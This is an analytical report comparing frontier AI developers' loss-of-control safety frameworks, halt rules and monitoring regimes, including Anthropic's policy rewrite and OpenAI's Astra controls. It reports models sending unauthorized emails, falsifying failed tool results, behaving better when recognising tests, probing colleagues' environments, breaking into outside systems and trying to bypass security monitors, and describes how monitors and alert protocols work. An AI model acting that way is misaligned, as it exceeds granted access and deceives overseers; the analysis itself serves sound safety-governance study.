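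### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

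For misuse, this reasoning has some force. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's prevents little. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer, and two such models are probably more dangerous than one. Google DeepMind seems to recognize this difference. Version 3.1 of its framework lists what other public models can do among the factors for deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, but omits it from the equivalent list for AI research and misalignment. In both cases, Google DeepMind still lets competitors' practices influence how well it secures the model weights. OpenAI's clause covers all the categories OpenAI tracks, including self-improvement.

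### Meta changes "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The second version of Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 7, 2026), adds loss of control to the existing categories of cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no practical way to regain that ability.

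Meta chose two outcomes to prevent by asking which means of control would have to fail before a disaster could happen, rather than by trying to list the disasters themselves. The first is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, either because new capabilities appear faster than the company can test them or because behavior in tests no longer predicts behavior in use. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation because it sabotages or evades the monitors.

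This partly solves a problem described in the first section, that loss of control may be fully observable only after it has happened, because a failing test program is visible earlier than a catastrophe. But a company that can no longer evaluate its models is badly placed to notice the failure. Meta allows for this by also counting cases where it cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that the model can evade detection.

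Meta tests models in two stages. The first uses fairly simple tasks, such as software work that would take a human professional at least two hours, or pursuing a hidden side task without doing the main one noticeably worse. A model that passes any of them moves on to realistic tests, such as doing the research of a senior engineer at Meta or getting past monitors undetected. If the model could substantially contribute to one of the dangerous scenarios, Meta analyzes it further, partly through safety cases, to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

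Meta's near-term mitigations are to expand its detection systems, write safety cases before models reach the later stage, research ways to keep models monitorable, and track how much autonomous research speeds up AI progress. These preparations are sensible, but only the detection systems would help with a dangerous model already in use.

The stop rule is harder to interpret. Meta's change log records that it changed the measure for critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The rule now lets Meta continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If no such safeguards exist, Meta must still stop development. Meta also concedes that the security a critical model needs, with access to the weights limited to very few people, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

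Meta also made it easier for a model to count as critical. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, but it can now qualify by contributing substantially to one during development. However, the new version is more permissive about what happens after a model qualifies. Its effect depends heavily on how Meta validates safeguards for loss of control, and Meta describes that process only in outline. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can approve a deployment.

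Meta treats escape much as OpenAI does. Neither company has a threshold for it, though it is what many people first picture when they hear "loss of control". Meta lists a model copying its weights out of the company, or acquiring money and computing power for itself, only under "emerging" outcomes, which it considers too poorly understood to test rigorously.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI chose a number. Under its framework of August 2025, it will deploy a model only if the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs when a prompt pressures it to. Meta uses the same test among its illustrative criteria, with a minimum score of 40 percent, alongside a maximum of 50 percent on a test of misaligned behavior by agents. If Meta's figure is the share of answers that are not lies, its limit is looser than xAI's. Meta applies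 it only to models that have reached certain capabilities, and weighs the result along with other evidence.

Honesty is relevant to loss of control because developers rely partly on what a model tells them about its own work. A dishonesty test also measures how a model tends to behave, which ordinary capability thresholds leave out. Stating a commitment as a number lets outsiders check whether the company kept it.

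The test doesn't measure loss of control. A model can sabotage a safety system without lying, and a model that lies under pressure may be far too weak to escape control. The limit is also very loose, since a model that lied in 49 percent of such situations would pass. And because the score is an average, a model that is honest in every routine case but deceptive in one crucial case would get an excellent score.

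*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., first issued in December 2025 and revised in 2026) found that xAI had set a risk tolerance for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. It also found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments between the February and August versions of its framework. Under its similarly tentative halt rule, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are material and unjustifiable.

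The table compares what each framework provides for misalignment or loss of control.

| Framework | Trigger | Named mitigation | Halt rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Model may undermine human control without monitoring (level 1) or despite it (level 2) | Automated monitoring at level 1; "future work" at level 2 | May put deployment or development on hold | Named councils approve the response plan |
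| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Same two levels, as illustrations | Monitoring is one possibility at level 1; "future work" at level 2 | None | Not specified for misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Level 1 only, in a lower tier | Examples include monitoring, limited access, audits and alignment training | Release and high-risk internal use wait for approval; development may continue | An unnamed governance function |
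| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical self-improvement | None yet specified for Critical | Halt development until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| Meta, 2026 | Model could substantially contribute to a failure of testing or monitoring | Detection, safety cases and research | At critical risk, develop only with validated safeguards | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
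| xAI, August 2025 | Lies at least half the time on MASK | General measures, not tied to a capability level | May temporarily shut a system down | Unclear |

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared all twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, taking their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. Wording such as "may consider" lowered a framework's score. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results.

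Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The study called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Their median score was 6 percent, the lowest of any kind of mitigation. OpenAI scored highest, at 30 percent, and nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks mostly described research directions. They called OpenAI's five claims desirable outcomes rather than measurable thresholds or planned interventions.

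Every company also scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, with Meta scoring highest at 22 percent. No company defined its tolerance in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. This also weakens the halt rules, because a promise to wait until the risk is acceptable binds a company only if it has decided in advance what "acceptable" means.

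Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent on the promise to halt, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. xAI's tentative shutdown clause earned the same score as OpenAI's firm instruction to halt, so the scores seem too coarse to rank individual promises. The written reasons for the scores are more informative.

The study has other limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. It scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. It also checked whether a framework included a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Siméon Campos, a co-author, had attacked responsible scaling policies in 2023. The scores predate Meta's new framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, both of which cover loss of control more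 fully than the documents they replaced.

### The case for leaving the response open

The developers gave reasons for their flexible wording. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind said that it cannot always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. It added that risk assessment is still a developing science and that its own judgments will often be partly subjective. Meta said threat modeling for loss of control was at an early stage and expected its thresholds to change. Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, saying that studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and clear threat models.

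Competition is another reason. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. They also accept that vagueness about loss of control may reflect reasonable uncertainty, since effective mitigations are still an open research problem.

The scientific argument is a good defense of the missing lists of safeguards. A company that doesn't know what will control a future model should admit it, since a confident list of unproven measures would be worse than no list. But the argument doesn't justify leaving out a halt rule, because a developer can promise to stop until it has a safeguard that works, even if it doesn't yet know which one will. OpenAI made that promise for Critical models without knowing what the safeguards would be. Google DeepMind included a weaker version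 in February 2025 and dropped it seven months later, when it still left level 2 to future work.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity advised companies and governments to deal with immature science by aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since capabilities and risks would keep changing while data remained scarce. They wanted developers to prevent intolerable outcomes rather than limit the damage afterwards. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, and loss of control falls mainly under two of them, model autonomy and deception. Their advice to accept imperfect thresholds is a sound answer to Cohere's reason for setting none, but developers still need to specify how they will respond when a rough threshold is crossed.

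Choosing the response later also assumes there will be time to choose. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to publish another update before any of its models reached the Critical level. In May 2026, a separate document on legal compliance still described the framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Ten weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of test results, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

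## Anthropic applies its own rule and replaces its promise to pause, early 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had a model close to AI R&D-4, one of its own thresholds for misalignment. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force since May 2025, was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

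Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. In an earlier wording, Anthropic had asked for a strong case, with accountability for both the reasoning and its implementation. It also expected to need security against theft by states, especially if a model dramatically accelerated AI progress. That ability later became a separate threshold, AI R&D-5.

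Anthropic (2025) practiced making the affirmative case with a pilot report on an older model, Claude Opus 4, which had not crossed the threshold. METR and an internal team reviewed the report.

### Not crossed, but hard to rule out

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For that reason, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the announcement, written to the standard that AI R&D-4 would have required.

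The evidence for the determination was thin. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, Opus 4.6 had done so well on most automated tests that they no longer provided useful evidence. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and to understand the organization's priorities. But the median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, and one employee put the gain at 700 percent.

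In one test that pointed the other way, Opus 4.6 used a new set of supporting tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. It said it was in a "gray zone" and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He was alarmed that the decision had rested on a staff survey, though he considered every other developer's system worse. The respondents also worked for the company whose obligations depended on their answers.

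Anthropic wrote the report it had promised for a model that crossed the threshold, without settling whether this model had crossed it. This was a sensible precaution, and an easy one because the promise required only a document. A company is much less likely to pause for months when it isn't sure that a model has crossed the threshold.

### The argument for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's report concerns sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Its argument has four main claims:

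- **Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.** People had used earlier models widely without seeing warning signs. Researchers who deliberately trained misaligned models had also found it hard to make them consistently or subtly misaligned. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score the new model's training tasks from 0 to 100 for how far they might encourage power-seeking, and no task that it managed to score got more than 18.
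- **The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals.** It did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, such as sending unauthorized emails, and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic put the overall pattern down to eagerness to complete assigned tasks.
- **Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.** It made too many ordinary mistakes to keep up a deception across many tests, and it usually failed at covert tasks when testers told it to try them.
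- **Opus 4.6 would find ambitious harm very difficult under the existing monitoring and security.** It had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans, or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

Anthropic did not think any of the first three claims was sufficient alone. It also acknowledged that the model might have rarer forms of misalignment that appear only in unusual situations.

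The report then applies these claims to eight routes to catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic itself, such as deliberately poor safety research and poisoned training data for future models. The other two involve rival AI developers and major governments. For each route, Anthropic rated how much different factors reduced the risk. It rated the model's apparent lack of harmful propensities as a strong factor for three routes and a moderate one for five. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate for five routes and weak for three. Anthropic's case therefore depended more on the model's propensities, which are hard to measure, than on the company's ability to stop it.

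Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", and gave no probability. It believed this described both the marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers, and the absolute risk, which the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

The argument would not hold for long. Anthropic listed developments that would put it in doubt, including a new model trained with five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or one whose reasoning had improved by three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. The report explaining the release of Opus 4.6 also came out shortly after the launch.

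### METR's review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had read an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It was "uncertain" about the third of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, and agreed or mostly agreed with the other three.

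This uncertainty matters because the second claim depends on the third. If the model could hide its goals, an assessment that found none would prove little, and Anthropic's ratings for lack of propensity would also be too favorable.

METR had two major objections. First, the model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests, while clearly misaligned actions such as cheating kept appearing. Second, Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. METR did not think a small employee survey would reliably catch dangerous new capabilities. It also thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to offer strong assurance.

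Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on those tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

METR (2026) also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model, and a sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe during those weeks.

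### What replaced the promise to pause

On February 24, two weeks after its notice about Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy that removed the promise to pause. The promise had included a narrow exception for extreme emergencies since 2023. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 so that it could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

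Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Two of the new thresholds concern misalignment. A model reaches the first, "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", when it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that serious sabotage is plausible. Anthropic recommends that a developer then make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

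The second threshold is the automation of research, which version 3.0 defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends strong arguments for three claims: that even users backed by powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, that malicious insiders could not either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. The standard of evidence should be very high, because by then AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety assessment and may be able to manipulate it. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, AI analysis of logs from all critical development work, and systematic alignment assessments. It said it could not, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

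Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which Opus 4.6 was approaching, along with the duty to write an affirmative case. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organization GovAI, point out that the new research threshold is the more distant one Anthropic had previously used for AI R&D-5. Anthropic still analyzes sabotage risk in its regular reports, but it no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it continues.

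#### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 gives two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the research threshold.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
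- **All relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

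These rules do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak or unknown safeguards. In that case, Anthropic does not have to delay, even if its own argument for safety is poor. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under the first rule, a halt can end because a competitor has caught up, even if the model is no safer than when the halt began.

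#### Reports and goals

Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined.

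Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. They also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Covering these models is an improvement for managing loss-of-control risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. An outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted.

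The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), again rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible, and the risk from automated research as very low. It concluded that Anthropic's work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The company was therefore giving up its promise to pause when, by its own account, it did not yet need to.

Later versions changed less. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective April 2, made the research threshold more precise. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities as a whole advance at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough. At twice the expected rate, a year that would normally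 bring a ninefold gain in effective compute would bring an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic also made explicit in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, from April 29, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, from May 26, mainly revised a weapons threshold and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and kept the appendix on competitors.

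### When a lone halt lowers the risk

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

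An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose developer A is careful and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Developer B is less careful, and its model has a 5 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9 percent.

| What happens | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total risk |
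|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| A halts and B carries on as before | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| A halts and B becomes more dangerous | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| A halts and B improves its safeguards | 0% | 3% | 3% |

A's halt removes 1.9 percentage points of risk, so it makes the world safer unless B responds in a way that raises B's risk by more than that. In general, if A's risk is *a* and B's is *b*, a halt by A lowers the total risk as long as B's risk rises by less than *a*(1 − *b*). The higher A's risk, the more B's risk has to rise before it is safer for A to continue.

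Anthropic's argument is weaker for loss of control. It works best for a developer whose models are much safer than its rival's, and a careful developer loses much of that advantage if nobody knows of a safeguard that works. Suppose both models have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 36 percent. If A halts and B's risk rises by the same proportion as in the third row of the table (60 percent), the total falls to 32 percent. In the table, the halt raised the total.

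The example also assumes that the two risks are independent, which is often wrong for misuse. As with OpenAI's clause on competitors, withdrawing one of two similar models removes very little misuse risk, so even a small increase in B's risk would outweigh the benefit. The assumption fits misalignment better, although a shared flaw in the two companies' training methods would make the risks overlap. The competitor argument, which Anthropic applies to every kind of risk, is therefore weakest for misalignment.

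If A halts, B might gain customers, staff and influence, and A's safety research might fall behind. But Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could lead others to act. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that abandoning the promise will do the reverse, emboldening developers who want to press ahead and making others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic did not estimate the size of any of these effects in its policy, so it showed that a lone halt could make things worse but not that it usually would.

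The new delay rules are looser than the argument justifies. They let Anthropic continue in any close race with a careless competitor, including the case in the second row, where halting would help. As a partial check, if Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify continuing when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But it has set no limit on how much risk those benefits may justify.

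Both developers in the example can also use the same argument, each continuing because the other would. The total risk then stays at 6.9 percent, whereas a joint halt would reduce it to zero for as long as it lasted. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the best solution would be outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

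### A broken promise

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but still objected to how Anthropic had used it. Habryka had argued since 2023 that the policies promised too much. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should answer for breaking its word.

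The dispute returned to the 2023 exchange over whether Anthropic had made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had defended the company then by pointing to the bold text on the second page. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only said it stated its conditions clearly, not that the company would never change them. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, since Hubinger had cited the conditions as commitments to dismiss a critic.

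Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, argued that Anthropic had also used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic partly agreed. He said the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, which reflected poor judgment. But he thought the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

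Anthropic replaced its promise to pause when only part of it was about to take effect. Opus 4.6 had not triggered a pause, and the more demanding requirements applied only at thresholds above AI R&D-4. Crossing AI R&D-4 itself would have required an affirmative case of the kind Anthropic had just written. But the company expected to cross that threshold soon, and under the old policy it would then have had to argue that its safeguards were adequate or stop. It removed that obligation before anyone could see whether it would comply.

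Mowshowitz also pointed out an important change in the exception for competitors. Previously, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Now Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards, unless it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful. He thought this ended the experiment in self-government and left only statements of intent. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost.

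### The case for dropping it

The defenders' best argument is that the old rule would have failed unnoticed. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it, and the evidence is usually ambiguous enough to let it avoid doing so. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Its example was biology, where models passed most of the quick tests. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

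Anthropic also said it could have defined the missing higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund came to a similar conclusion. They thought the company had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and explain why. The second would have tempted the company to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They preferred the third, though their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

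The Opus 4.6 case supports part of this argument. Anthropic had to rely on a small survey and conflicting test results to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. But it wrote the report despite the doubt, so the episode is evidence that the thresholds were ambiguous, not that Anthropic was reading them leniently to avoid a pause.

Dropping the promise also has drawbacks that more transparency may not make up for. Williams and Freund expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk will cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the new reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

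Anthropic could also have moved its requirement for security against the most capable states into its recommendations for the industry, and kept a promise to halt any model whose own misalignment risk it could not show to be acceptable. The security requirement, which concerns theft, was Anthropic's clearest example of one that no company could meet alone. The research organization RAND describes such security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The remaining promise would have covered only the kind of risk for which the competitor argument is weakest.

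Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after years of advocating if-then commitments, would probably still have objected to a narrower promise. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and may regret them. A narrower promise would also have left Anthropic to judge whether its own case was good enough. METR's review of Opus 4.6 shows how much doubt can remain even when the company and its reviewers agree about the risk.

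## Monitoring, containment and limits on internal use as the response, 2026

A developer that has crossed a loss-of-control threshold and does not intend to stop must continue under restrictions, most obviously AI control and limits on what its own staff may do with the model. Most companies' frameworks mentioned such measures only as examples or research plans. By November 2026, OpenAI had turned several of them into working rules with deadlines and people responsible for them. It tightened these rules partly because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July.

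### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A limited number of staff used the model under monitoring. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI withdrew access after the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught.

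Before restoring access to the model, the company wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

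OpenAI then re-ran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

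This is a small but complete example of a halt and restart, and few companies have published one. But the evidence for restarting was fairly weak, because OpenAI gave no figures or pass mark and mostly tested for failures it already knew about. It acknowledged that a replay does not always lead the model to attempt the same thing again. The person who decides whether a paused session can continue also wants the task finished.

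OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, so developers also need to limit and monitor its use and be able to pause it. That is good advice as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. Developers would need stronger evidence of safety before anyone used a model that could cause severe harm the first time it failed.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

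On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra and began to restrict internal work on the model. It isolated the testing environments, limited access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the weights.

The monitoring rules followed on August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Until then, the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools, such as software that runs code. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its baseline for Astra. For Astra itself, the rule covered every use with tools.

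The system's classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

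An alert that nobody can explain leads to a pause, which puts the burden of proof in the right place. The speed is less reassuring, because the two half-hours add up to an hour, not counting any time before the monitor notices something. An hour may be soon enough if a model has written bad code that engineers can still remove, but it is far too long if the model is copying data out of the company or attacking someone else's computers.

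OpenAI has also acted more slowly than its own rule requires. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on September 20 the monitor detected within 15 minutes that an agent was contacting an outside service, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The new security standards added what OpenAI called "great cost and delays". In mid-August, a significant number of Astra tasks had yet to move to more secure systems, and the company moved safety research first.

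A surcharge of a fifth for monitoring is substantial but much cheaper than a halt. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to monitor it, so cost is a poor reason to leave monitoring out of a framework.

### A test and several vetoes

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned for two sources of harm: people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorized actions. It noted that the second danger existed during internal development as well as after release.

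On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, disclosed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that Astra also had to undergo an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Companies have usually tested models before public release, which METR had argued was too late for misalignment, so this rule improves the timing. Lehane did not give a pass mark.

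Results that OpenAI had published a week earlier show what the evidence might look like. In one test, the company gave models very hard or impossible hacking problems and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions. These are large improvements, but how much they prove depends on whether Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

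OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that such a case could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

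凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main operating rules:

- Several senior managers review the safety argument, and each of them can veto the run. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.
- The managers in charge of the run answer for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
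- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- The company can trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into another model's training data or grading, and can undo the effects.

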